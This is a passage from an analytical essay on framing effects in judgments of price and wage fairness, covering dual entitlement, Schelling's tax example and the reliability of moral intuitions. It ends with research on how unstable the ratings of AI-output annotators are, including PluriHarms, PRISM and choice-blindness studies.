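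Some people seem to reject price differences even when they know that costs explain them, so ignorance about costs is probably not the whole explanation. The same article found that explaining price differences and drawing attention to costs were only modestly effective. In a second survey by Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, Dutch respondents disliked higher supermarket prices in places with high rents about as much as higher umbrella prices in the rain. The share who found the practice clearly acceptable was 48 percentage points lower than the share who found it clearly unacceptable for the supermarkets, and 47 points lower for the umbrellas.

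A survey could distinguish between misjudged markups and dual entitlement as explanations by telling respondents what the dealer paid for the car and earned on each sale. If the wording affects verdicts because people guess at the markup, the gap between the two versions should shrink. If the wording affects which price people consider normal, much of the gap should remain.

### Motives and power

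People may also care about why a firm changed its price. Campbell (1999), in *Why did you do that?*, found that consumers inferred a firm's motive from context and judged the same price unfair if they inferred a negative motive and fair if they did not. A surcharge during a shortage might look like exploiting desperate buyers, while the end of a discount might look like routine business.

This account explains the answers to one of the 1986 questions better than gain-and-loss accounting does. A landlord learns that a tenant has taken a job near the house and is therefore likely to stay, and raises the rent by $40 a month more than planned. As with the shovels, the landlord gains and the tenant loses, but 91 percent of respondents called this unfair. Kahneman and colleagues attribute the near-unanimity to the landlord deliberately exploiting one person's dependence. Inferred motives could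 also explain why the size of the grocery chain's premium made so little difference, since taking advantage of captive customers is much the same act whether the premium is 5 percent or 15.

The doll auction doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because donating the proceeds both removes the store's gain and gives it a charitable motive. The same is true of a result from Buccafusco and colleagues, in which fewer than one in five respondents called a price increase unfair after learning that the extra revenue would pay for workers' leave. An apology would be a cleaner test because it doesn't change who gets the money, and Buccafusco and colleagues list apologies among the things that made people more accepting.

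Fairness judgments also depend on who gains, in a way that dual entitlement does not predict. *When Goliath sells to David* (Jauernig, Uhl and Pies, 2024) reports an experiment in which 491 participants read about a hospital that was desperate for staff or supplies during the pandemic. Some read about a caregiver whose pay was 30 percent higher than usual because of increased demand, and others about a wholesaler of face masks whose price was 30 percent higher than usual for the same reason. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that the higher level was fair. The average rating was 5.41 for the caregiver and 2.88 for the wholesaler.

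Jauernig and colleagues attribute this difference to perceived power. Participants thought the caregiver had less power relative to the hospital than the wholesaler did, and those who saw the seller as weaker tended to judge the increase fairer. Ratings of whether the seller acted intentionally did not help predict the verdicts. This is only weak evidence against Campbell's account, because someone can sell masks intentionally without a bad motive. The caregiver and wholesaler also differ in many ways besides power, including whether they sell their own labour.

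Hardship also makes people more likely to object to a price increase, but many object without it. In Maxwell's survey of 72 Florida students, described by Eyster and colleagues, 86 percent objected when hardship had driven up demand, and 69 percent objected when the rise in demand was ordinary. More recent research by Campbell and others, reported by UC Riverside (2025), found that people perceive harm when a price restricts access to a necessary product, and then judge the price immoral even if it follows supply and demand. But Buccafusco and colleagues got broadly the same answers about potato chips as about hand sanitizer, so it is unclear how much necessity adds during a shortage.

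Power and hardship are unlikely to explain the different verdicts in the car pair, because the dealer, the buyer and the shortage are the same in both descriptions. Inferred motive remains a serious alternative to dual entitlement. Both explanations may also apply together, since people could infer greed because a firm has departed from the price they consider normal.

### Reference points learned from experience

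Dual entitlement lacks evidence from an experiment that changes people's reference point without changing the description they judge. Herz and Taubinsky came close in *What Makes a Price Fair?* (2018), where they gave people different market experiences and then had everyone play the same game for money.

Their main experiment had 150 participants, and its first phase lasted 15 rounds. In each round, proposers offered a responder a share of 100 chips. In some markets, two proposers competed for one responder, which raised the average offer to 78 chips. In others, two responders competed for one proposer, and the average offer was 31.

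In the second phase, each proposer faced one responder in an ultimatum game. The proposer offered a division, and the responder stated the smallest number of chips they would accept. If the offer was below that minimum, both got nothing. A responder who named a high minimum therefore risked real money to avoid an unfair deal. Both groups of responders faced the same rules, but in the first round of this phase, those used to high offers demanded 49 chips on average and those used to low offers demanded 36. The difference averaged about 10 chips over all 15 rounds.

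Herz and Taubinsky represent this with a simple model. A responder who receives a payoff π out of a total Π feels entitled to a share r of the total, and gets utility

U = π − β × max(rΠ − π, 0),

where β measures how much they mind getting less than their due. (The full model has another term for getting more than one's due.) Each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an offer of x chips gives a total of x + 3(100 − x) = 300 − 2x. Setting the utility of accepting to zero gives the smallest acceptable offer,

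x = 300βr / (1 + β + 2βr).

With β at the estimated value of 0.67, a responder who feels entitled to 60 percent of the total should demand about 49 chips, and one who feels entitled to 40 percent should demand about 36. These match the observed averages. The results fit equally well if everyone feels entitled to half and the two groups differ in β, at 0.94 and 0.46. Past offers may have changed what people thought they deserved, or how much unfairness mattered to them compared with money, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

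Two further experiments, which brought the total to 444 participants, separated the effect of the offers people had seen from the effect of what they had earned. In one, proposers and responders swapped roles between phases, so a person who had seen low offers might have profited from them. In the other, everyone learned the average offers in both markets. Herz and Taubinsky attribute 50 to 75 percent of the overall effect to the offers people had seen and the rest to their own earnings. People may learn what counts as a normal price partly by seeing what others pay.

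Participants were probably not just repeating familiar numbers, since learning about offers in the other market did not change their behaviour during the first phase. Rational expectations don't explain the result either. Once people knew the rules of the second game, their experience in a different market should not have affected what they expected from it.

This makes the dual entitlement explanation of the framing effects more credible, because it shows that a history of prices can change what people will accept as fair even when the wording stays the same. It also suggests that two people could read the same description of the dealer and start from different reference prices, depending on what they are used to paying. It does not show that a phrase like "list price" has the same effect as 15 rounds of trading.

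## Are the two descriptions really equivalent?

People who judge ending a discount to be fairer than adding a surcharge are not mistaken if it really is fairer. The argument that they are mistaken depends on two premises.

1. The two acts in each pair leave everyone with the same money.
2. Whether an act is fair depends only on how much money it leaves everyone with.

It follows that the two acts are equally fair. Anyone who calls one unfair and the other acceptable is therefore wrong about one of them, though the argument doesn't establish which.

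### Do the acts leave everyone with the same money?

Premise 1 is only roughly true of the scenarios the Canadian interviewers read out. The two changes in purchasing power differ slightly, and the car question leaves out the list price. More importantly, respondents judge the situation they imagine, and the wording can affect what they imagine.

Two statements are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that changing one's verdict between two such statements is irrational only if they are also information equivalent, which means that a listener can't infer anything relevant from the speaker's choice of one over the other. When the choice does convey relevant information, they call this information leakage. For example, "75% lean" and "25% fat" are logically equivalent descriptions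 of ground beef. But Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the view that "75% lean" implies that beef is typically less lean than this, which is a reason to rate it more highly.

In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie review their experiments, which found that speakers do leak information in this way. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. When black came up three times, 83 percent reported the number of black rolls if the die had one black side, but only 36 percent did if it had five. People tended to mention the color that had come up more often than expected. Listeners seem to pick up on such habits. In another experiment, participants poured water from a full glass into an empty one and then had to hand one over. Those asked for "a half-empty cup" chose the glass that had started full more often than those asked for "a half-full cup".

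The inference follows from Bayes' rule. If speakers use a frame more often when some background fact is true, hearing that frame should make a listener more confident of the fact. Suppose a dealer moves from $19,800 to the list price of $20,000. A speaker can truthfully say that the dealer "ended a $200 discount" or "raised the price by $200". Suppose also that speakers mention the discount 80 percent of the time if buyers normally pay list price, and 40 percent of the time if buyers normally pay less. A listener who starts out thinking the two equally likely should then conclude that

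P(list price is normal | "ended a discount") = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.67

P(list price is normal | "raised the price") = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25.

These probabilities are invented, but they show how a listener could reasonably be more lenient after hearing about a discount. In an experiment, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so it carries no information, but the listener usually doesn't know that.

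The descriptions in the Canadian surveys differ by more than leakage. They aren't logically equivalent, because they gave respondents different facts. One dealer had been selling at list price and the other below it. One company operates without inflation and the other with 12 percent inflation. The question is whether those differences should affect judgments of fairness.

Information leakage is also a limited defense. It explains why a verdict might reasonably move, but not why it should move by 30 or 40 points. Sher and McKenzie say they don't know how much leakage matters in more complicated cases such as the disease problem. In a preliminary experiment, 81 percent of people who preferred the certain program described that program in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble, so the wording of the certain option can reveal which program the speaker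 favors. But that experiment let people word each option separately, whereas the original problem uses the same wording for both.

### Does fairness depend only on the money?

Premise 2 is much harder to defend. Suppose two stores raise the price of a heater by $20 in December, but only one had advertised that it would hold its prices until spring. Customers of both stores pay the same extra amount, but one store has broken a promise. Intentions can matter too. A landlord who raises the rent by $40 to cover repairs collects the same amount as one who raises it because the tenant can't easily leave.

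Most people reject premise 2. Kahneman and colleagues asked about a house painter who pays two assistants $9 an hour, then moves into landscaping, where wages are lower, and cuts their pay to $7. Only 37 percent of respondents called this unfair, although 83 percent had objected when the photocopying shop made the same cut. Respondents seem to have thought that the change of trade ended the old arrangement. A majority can be wrong about morality, but someone who accepts premise 2 has to say that a broken promise never makes a price less fair unless it costs somebody money.

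Expectations are harder to assess. Kahneman and colleagues asked about a gardener, Mr. Green, who pays two workers $7 an hour and learns that others would do the work for $6. When his business was doing poorly, 67 percent said it would be fair to replace the workers or bargain their wages down, compared with 25 percent when it was doing well. Asked to predict what he would do, 75 percent expected him to try to cut labor costs when business was poor, and 49 percent when it was good. People can plan around what they expect, so disappointing an expectation may be a real wrong. But people may also excuse a practice just because it is common.

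A defender of the argument can weaken premise 2 to allow that fairness may depend on promises, expectations, intentions and past dealings as well as money. The two acts in a pair may still be alike in all those respects, though that depends on the pair.

### What remains of each pair

The differing verdicts are easiest to defend in the bonus pair. A wage is what the employer has agreed to pay for the work, while a bonus may be a share in good years. The scenario mentions that business is no longer growing as it had been, so a bonus of this kind would not be due. But the interviewers said only that workers had been getting the bonus each year, not that it depended on growth. Even if a bonus is a weaker promise than a wage, workers who had come to rely on it for rent would have nearly as much reason to complain as workers whose wages fell. The verdicts differ by 41 points, and we can't tell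 how many respondents thought the bonus was conditional. A version in which the contract guaranteed the bonus would help to settle this.

In the inflation pair, the wage in dollars is also an agreed term, and cutting it changes the agreement in a way that a small raise does not. The dollar wage determines how easily a worker can pay debts that are fixed in dollars. If a worker earns $3,000 a month and owes $1,000 a month on a mortgage, the mortgage takes a third of the wage, and a wage cut increases that share while a raise reduces it.

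- After a 7 percent cut without inflation, the worker earns $2,790 and has $1,790 left, which is 10.5 percent less than before.
- After a 5 percent raise with 12 percent inflation, the worker earns $3,150 and has $2,150 left. This buys what about $1,920 used to buy, a fall of only 4 percent.

So premise 1 fails for workers with large debts. However, the mortgage is lighter because of inflation, not the employer. A raise that fully matched inflation would have left the worker with $2,360, worth about $2,107 at the old prices. By giving only 5 percent, the employer costs the worker about $188 a month at those prices, compared with $210 for the wage cut. Someone who judges the employer by the harm it causes should therefore see little difference between the two cases, but someone who judges by the worker's hardship may see a large one. For a worker without debts whose pay is due for renegotiation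 anyway, the main difference is the number on the payslip, and money illusion could plausibly explain any remaining gap in fairness judgments.

In the car pair, customers usually understand that a seller can end a discount. But most car buyers have no continuing arrangement with the dealer, and unless the dealer advertised the discount to them, they haven't been promised anything in either version. The shortage and the opportunity to profit from it are also the same in both versions. Premise 1 holds only if the final prices match, and then only the list price differs. Some people may see the list price as a public assurance that dealers won't exploit a shortage, which would make exceeding it worse. This seems a weak reason for opposite verdicts, so a car pair that stated every price would be a better test for error than the one in the surveys.

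### Schelling's tax example

The economist Thomas Schelling described a case in which the money really is the same under both descriptions. The table below shows an invented tax schedule for couples.

| Couple's income | Tax with no child | Tax with one child | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| $200,000 | $50,000 | $47,000 | $3,000 |

A government could describe the same four tax bills as either an exemption for children or a surcharge on childless couples. The exemption treats childless couples as the standard case, so having a child saves the richer couple $3,000 but the poorer couple only $1,000. Many people find it unfair to give more to rich parents. The surcharge treats couples with a child as the standard case, so the richer childless couple pays an extra $3,000 and the poorer one an extra $1,000, which many people find fair.

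Let D(y) be the tax on a childless couple with income y minus the tax on a couple with the same income and one child. D(y) is both the value of the exemption and the size of the surcharge. No tax schedule can satisfy both the view that the exemption should not be larger for the rich, which requires D(200,000) ≤ D(40,000), and the view that the surcharge should be larger for the rich, which requires D(200,000) > D(40,000).

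*Framing and Taxation* (McCaffery and Baron, 2003) recounts how Schelling tried this on his students. They objected to a larger child deduction for the rich, then to an equally large surcharge on the childless poor. Kahneman retells the story in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Helping the Poor Is Not Intuitive* (2012) concludes from it that people who want to help the poor shouldn't trust their intuitions about how to do it.

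This is a purer case than the price pairs because there is only one tax schedule. Nobody has broken a promise or changed an earlier arrangement, so premise 1 and the weakened version of premise 2 both hold. The word "surcharge" may still suggest that the government disapproves of childless couples, which could be a good reason to prefer the exemption overall. But that disapproval wouldn't explain why people change their minds about whether the rich or the poor should get the larger amount.

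People who choose the amounts themselves may have different starting taxes in mind. Someone who wants to help the poor and takes the tax on childless couples as given will choose a larger exemption for poor parents. If they instead take the tax on parents as given, they will choose a larger surcharge for the childless rich. The two schedules differ, but both favor the poor, so the person hasn't necessarily contradicted themselves. A clean test has to give people the final tax bills.

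### Tests of the tax example

McCaffery and Baron ran such a test online with 49 people, who each saw both descriptions. On one screen, a couple who earned $25,000 and had children might pay $3,000 in tax, with a $1,000 surcharge if they had no children. On the matching screen, a childless couple with the same income would pay $4,000, with a $1,000 bonus if they had children. Each screen also showed a couple earning $100,000, with a surcharge or bonus of $3,000 or $6,000. Participants rated whether the amounts favored high or low earners too much, and separately whether the surcharge or bonus was fair overall. They saw 32 screens in random order, including some about marriage instead of children.

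The results supported Schelling. For one-earner couples, 19 of the 49 participants thought on average that the child bonus gave too much to high earners and that the equivalent surcharge took too much from low earners. One participant showed the opposite pattern, and 29 showed neither. For two-earner couples, 13 participants showed the first pattern and one showed the opposite. The reversal was far from universal, but it was almost always in the same direction. Participants also rated bonuses as fairer than surcharges overall.

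These participants found the study on the web and earned $3 for taking part, so they may not be typical taxpayers. McCaffery and Baron also report that Stefan Traub rejected Schelling's hypothesis in an earlier study of 219 employees of German firms.

Later evidence from politicians supports Schelling. FREE Policy Briefs' *When Fair Isn't Fair* describes a survey by Colin Kuehnhanss and Bruno Heyndels with usable answers from 608 local politicians in Flanders. One group said how much more a couple with a first child should receive each month than a childless couple, and the other said how much less the childless couple should receive. Both groups were setting the same difference, but their average answers ran in opposite directions.

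| Couple's monthly income | "How much more" with a child | "How much less" without |
|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | €330 | €178 |
| €6,000 | €132 | €368 |

The question did not specify what either couple received, so the politicians may have assumed different starting benefits. This makes it a less strict test than McCaffery and Baron's, but the result suggests that experience with public budgets does not protect people from the effect.

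Another of McCaffery and Baron's experiments changed only the unit of measurement. They asked 62 people to state fair taxes for various households, sometimes in dollars and sometimes as a percentage. For an income of $25,000, the average answer was about 9 percent either way. For $200,000, it was 16.8 percent (about $33,600) when people answered in dollars and 24.6 percent (about $49,200) when they answered in percentages. Changing the unit seems to give people no information about what a rich household deserves to pay.

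McCaffery and Baron think that people approach such questions with several independent principles, such as avoiding penalties, helping children and expecting the rich to pay more, and apply whichever one the wording makes most noticeable. Their paper *Thinking About Tax* calls the general tendency an isolation effect, in which people focus on what is in front of them and neglect other relevant information. If this is right, each answer may express something the person values, and the error is ignoring the other things they value.

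### Can it be rational to change one's verdict?

Kahneman drew a more pessimistic conclusion from framing effects. LitCharts' study guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow* paraphrases him as saying that our moral intuitions too often rely on descriptions and not on substance. Kahneman and Sunstein argue in *Indignation* that moral intuitions work much like other intuitions. A fast, automatic system produces them, and a slower, reflective one may or may not override them. On this view, people who notice the conflict may have no deeper opinion about the tax schedule to fall back on.

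The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) that some framing effects are rational. A person can know that two descriptions describe the same act and still value it differently under each, because each draws attention to different reasons. His best-known example is Agamemnon, who can see the sacrifice of his daughter both as murder and as obedience to a goddess. In the tax case, the exemption draws attention to the needs of poor parents, while the surcharge highlights the greater means of the childless rich. Someone might find both considerations persuasive even after doing the arithmetic.

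This is a good defense of having mixed reactions to one policy, but a much less convincing defense of two final verdicts, since D(200,000) can't be both larger and no larger than D(40,000). Someone who has taken both considerations into account still has to decide how much each matters.

### Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses framing effects to challenge moral intuitions in general, in an argument described in Demaree-Cotton's *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016). He argues that they make these intuitions unreliable in many circumstances. Since we ought to know this, we aren't justified in trusting such an intuition, even if it is true, unless we can support it by inference from other beliefs.

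Demaree-Cotton replies that a framing effect threatens reliability only if it is large enough. She measures its size as the difference between the percentages of people who make a given judgment under each frame, and treats that difference as the chance that the frame determined a randomly chosen person's answer. In a study by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, participants judged a man who lied about a defect in a car he was selling. When the version with a stranger as the buyer came first and the version with a friend came last, 88 percent thought it worse to lie to the friend. In the opposite order, 66 percent did. By her measure, the chance that the order determined a participant's answer was fairly small, at 22 percent. Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that a 45 percent chance of error would be too high, and Demaree-Cotton is unsure whether the evidence on framing shows as much unreliability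 as he needs for his argument.

By her measure, the three fairness pairs are at 29 to 41 percent, uncomfortably close to that threshold, and those figures are minimums.

However, a verdict's chance of depending on the frame differs from its chance of being wrong. Suppose both premises hold, so that the same verdict is correct for both versions of a pair. A person who changes their verdict is then wrong under one frame and right under the other. If 41 percent of people change their verdict in the bonus pair, those changes alone produce an average error rate of 20.5 percent. But the people who never change disagree with each other, so some of them must be wrong too. If both the wage cut and the loss of the bonus are acceptable, 61 percent of respondents were wrong about the first and 20 percent about the second, an average of 40.5 percent. If both are unfair, the average is 59.5 percent. The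 same calculation for the car pair gives 43.5 percent if both acts are unfair and 56.5 percent if both are acceptable.

These error rates are high enough to worry anyone who wants to rely on intuitions about fair prices. But if the number of people who change their verdicts is the minimum consistent with the survey results, framing accounts for at most half of the error, and ordinary disagreement accounts for the rest. The calculation also assumes that the paired acts are morally equivalent. If ending a bonus is fairer than cutting wages, the majority could be right in both cases.

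Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing separate groups can't accurately measure how far framing affects moral judgments. They tested four types of framing effect by giving the same people both versions, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. That conclusion may not extend to judgments about prices and wages.

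Counting changed verdicts can also miss part of the effect. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow argues that framing's influence on how strongly people hold an intuition is a problem even if framing rarely changes which intuition they have. The published Canadian percentages would not show a change in strength.

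## Do the people who rate AI outputs show the same sensitivity?

No published study appears to have tested the car, inflation or bonus pairs on people who rate AI outputs. The available evidence comes from other judgments that annotators make, such as how harmful a request is or which of two answers is better. It suggests that wording and question format affect annotators' answers, but gives little indication of how large the effect would be for prices and wages.

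Studies of annotators report several kinds of instability that are easy to confuse. Someone may answer two equivalent wordings differently, answer the same question differently on another day, or fail to notice that a researcher has replaced their answer. Only the first is a framing effect, but the second is still useful to measure because it indicates how often two answers would differ even if the wording stayed the same.

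### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types. In the dealer example, they would look like this:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion about the dealer and picks something because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is an opinion that the annotator forms while answering, from whatever the question makes salient. The word "surcharge" may bring the shortage to mind, and the word "discount" may suggest a favour that the dealer was free to end.
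- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as an annotator misreading the scale.
- A genuine preference is a view the annotator already holds and would keep under another wording, for example that sellers should not profit from shortages.

The idea of a non-attitude comes from political surveys. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers were often close to random. The idea of a constructed preference comes from research on decision-making, which Paul Slovic summarised in 1995.

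A single click looks the same in all four cases, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking again to tell them apart. They suspect a non-attitude if an annotator later answers the identical question differently, and a constructed preference if the answer changes with the wording. The distinction matters for training because a non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference reveals at least one thing the annotator cares about.

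### Equivalent requests with different harm ratings

The nearest thing to a framing experiment on annotators uses PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Its creators did not include reworded versions of the same request, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for requests that happened to be alike. They used a small language model to turn each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compared the embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity,

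similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. With a threshold of 0.7, they found seven pairs of requests. One hundred annotators had rated these, which gave 673 cases in which the same person rated both members of a pair.

Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs of similar requests differed in how harmful they were, for instance because one request asked for more graphic detail than the other. They treated the other three pairs as equivalent.

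| Subject of the pair | People who rated both | Average ratings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Looking for weaknesses in software | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Unsafe operation of a nuclear reactor | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Across the three pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of the 281 cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5 percent. One person gave 100 to one version of the reactor request and 0 to the other.

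These figures only partly resemble the 1986 results. In the Canadian surveys, a change of wording shifted the group's answers as a whole in one direction. Among the PluriHarms pairs, only the reactor pair shows a clear shift in the average rating, about 15 points. In the software pair, more than a fifth of people changed their ratings by over 30 points, but the average moved by only 1.1 points because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. Different people may have reacted to the wording in opposite ways, or many of them may have been inconsistent.

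To separate these explanations, we would need to know how often people give ratings more than 30 points apart when they see the same request twice, but PluriHarms annotators never rated the same request twice. Some of them were probably careless, because in about 8 percent of cases on the four non-equivalent pairs, the annotator rated the request that should have been less harmful as more harmful by over 15 points. The 16.7 percent figure is therefore best read as how often ratings of similar requests differed by a large amount, and wording explains an unknown part of those differences.

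The three pairs may also not be equivalent. A single researcher judged that they were, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that independent validation would strengthen that judgment. The two questions about bank executives concern different facts and are alike only in being harmless. In the software pair, one version includes a statement that the weaknesses will not be exploited, while the other includes a request for detailed steps. Someone who rates the second version as more harmful may be responding to a real difference. The two reactor requests seem closest in meaning, though they mention different safeguards.

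Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people each rated two reworded pairs from PluriHarms. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points per pair, and the shift was statistically significant for one of the two. This is some support for a real effect of wording, but the survey is too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

### Consistent annotators and harsher ratings

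Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators with below-average inconsistency rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the rest did, and that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts. These results do not come from reworded pairs, so they do not show that framing effects corrupted the labels.

They come from a measure of how much an annotator's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm. Three language models assigned requests to 36 themes, and Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For every annotator who had rated at least five requests in a theme, they calculated

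inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same size from that annotator's ratings.

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings within a theme vary about as much as a random selection of their ratings. Most annotators had ratios below 1, so they generally responded to what the requests were about. The "more consistent" annotators are those with ratios below the median.

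An annotator can have a high ratio without contradicting themselves. Suppose a theme contains five different requests. One annotator considers all of them dangerous and rates each at 90. Another considers three dangerous and two harmless, and rates them 90, 90, 90, 20 and 20. The second annotator has more variance within the theme and a lower average, 62 instead of 90, but may have paid closer attention to the differences between the requests. This could account for part of the strong negative correlation of −0.65 between annotators' inconsistency and their average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the correlation as evidence that unstable annotators are more permissive. That may also be true, but the measure can't separate unstable ratings from ratings that differ because the requests do.

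To see how this affects majority labels, they repeatedly drew groups of five annotators and counted a request as harmful if most of the group rated it above 50. The label changed for 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent annotators instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent ones. They do not explain how the 18.6 percent figure follows from these counts.

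The experiment shows that the choice of annotators can change the labels, and that a filter meant to remove noise may also remove people with more lenient views. A company that filtered its annotators this way before asking about the dealer could end up with a harsher panel, whether or not the remaining annotators were less sensitive to wording.

Inconsistent annotators would also be hard to identify in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the inconsistency ratio from people's age, sex, education, income, politics and several psychological traits, but found almost no relationship. The ratio varied more between themes than between people. This suggests that some topics are harder to judge consistently than others, and that inconsistency is not confined to a few bad workers.

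### The same question on different occasions

To look for changes over time, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language models' responses in conversation. They found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated similar material, using a similarity threshold of 0.9. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those pairs, or about 20 percent. But about half of the 136 pairs contained responses that were not identical, and a different response can deserve a different score. The share also depends on which pairs are counted, and was about 55 percent in a robustness check that used almost 44,000 pairs at the same threshold.

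Only 44 cases involved the same person rating an identical prompt and response from the same model more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the same polite reply to a greeting at 10, 50 and 100. These differences are not framing effects, since nothing in the material changed.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They based these classifications partly on content, calling conflicting scores a non-attitude if the response was clearly fine and gave nobody a reason for a strong opinion. They put all 18 greetings and other generic exchanges in that category, which their method almost guaranteed. Only 4 cases involved contested values, and they classified 3 of these as constructed preferences. That fits the idea that people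 form moral verdicts as they answer, but 4 cases are too few to support it on their own. Because they selected cases where the scores conflicted, the proportions do not show how common each type is among all ratings.

The evidence on moral judgments over time is much better. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many years of life the transplant would add, how many children depended on them and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over a period of up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session.

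The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. If these departures are independent, two answers to the same pair will conflict about 11 percent of the time at the low end of that range (2 × 0.06 × 0.94) and 32 percent at the high end (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). A study that gave people like these two wordings and counted every conflict between their answers as a framing effect would therefore find many such effects even if the wording made no difference.

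Answers were most stable when nearly all the facts favoured one patient and less stable when some facts favoured one patient and some the other. People also have to balance competing considerations in the price and wage scenarios, so annotators' answers might be fairly unstable there too. Layout could have contributed a little to the instability in the patient study, because Keswani and colleagues changed the order of the facts and the side on which each patient appeared to keep people from recognising the repeated pairs.

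Changing one's answer over two weeks is not necessarily a mistake. Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell which from the choices alone. A pure framing effect is harder to excuse, because the person has been given no reason to change their mind between the two answers.

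### Failing to notice a swapped answer

People may also be less aware of their own choices than the word "preference" suggests. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific each compare 20 pairs of AI responses, as annotators do for reward models. After some of the choices, participants saw the response they had chosen on a new page and were asked to justify it. On four trials per participant, they instead saw the response they had rejected and were told they had chosen it.

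Participants failed to report the swap in 91 percent of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of their swaps. Many justified the response they had rejected. One participant chose the better response, then praised the accuracy of the other, which contained obvious errors. Earlier experiments found this effect, called choice blindness, with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

Some participants probably noticed more than they reported. Wu used language models to code the justifications and counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the displayed response was not the one they had chosen. By Wu's count, 40 percent of participants showed some sign of awareness, and some justifications described the response the participant had originally chosen. The pairs were also short, unfamiliar texts in which participants had no personal stake. In the earlier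 experiments on moral opinions, people detected between a third and half of the swaps.

The swaps bear most directly on written explanations. If people can explain a choice they never made, then a fluent explanation of why the dealer acted unfairly is weak evidence that the annotator would reach the same verdict under another wording. Failing to notice a swap is not a framing effect, and it does not mean that the original choice was wrong. In ordinary annotation, the system records the click before anyone asks for a reason, and nobody swaps the answers afterwards. Wu tested how wrong labels affect a reward model in a separate experiment.

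### How the form of the question changes labels

Annotators' answers also depend on whether a developer asks them to rate each response separately or to compare two responses. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same 33 annotators rate single responses from 1 to 5 and, on a separate occasion, say which of two responses was better or that they had no preference. The study used 720 conversations from an Anthropic dataset, each with two candidate responses.

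When the same person rated two responses and also compared them directly, the preference implied by the ratings matched the direct comparison only 60 percent of the time. Rating response A at 4 and response B at 2, for example, implies a preference for A. Two different annotators who both made direct comparisons agreed 59 percent of the time. On this rough measure, changing the format for the same person produced about as much disagreement as having a different person make the comparison.

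Outright contradictions, where the annotator favoured opposite responses in the two formats, were much rarer, at about 12 percent of cases. In the other 88 percent, the formats agreed or one of them yielded no preference. The earlier *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found a mismatch in 58 percent of 500 human comparisons, and ties probably explain much of that as well. People gave many responses the top score of 7, and two responses with the same score count as equal even if the annotator would prefer one when asked to choose.

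Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators did the two tasks at different times, so some of the mismatch could be the kind of change over time that Keswani and colleagues measured. A third session repeating one of the formats would have shown how much.

It is not clear whether comparisons or ratings are the better format. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons produced more agreement between annotators than ratings did. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports more agreement with comparisons for aesthetic judgments. Individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they made comparisons, against 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings. Annotators also used the rating scale very differently. Some gave the highest or lowest score 10 percent of the time, and others 81 percent. Comparisons avoid this problem because annotators don't have to decide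 what each score means.

Comparing responses would not make an annotator notice a frame, though, because both responses are based on the same description of what the dealer did. If the user has written about a surcharge, both answers are about a surcharge.

Older work on training classifiers found that seemingly minor changes to a question can shift a whole group of annotators' answers in the same direction. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented simple rules for four settings, including a dress code and a policy on which dogs may live in an apartment building. Each rule prohibited three features, such as a large dog. Some workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the rule and said whether an item violated it. Others, who did not see the rule, only said whether each feature was present. For this second group, the researchers counted an item as a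 violation if a worker reported any of the features.

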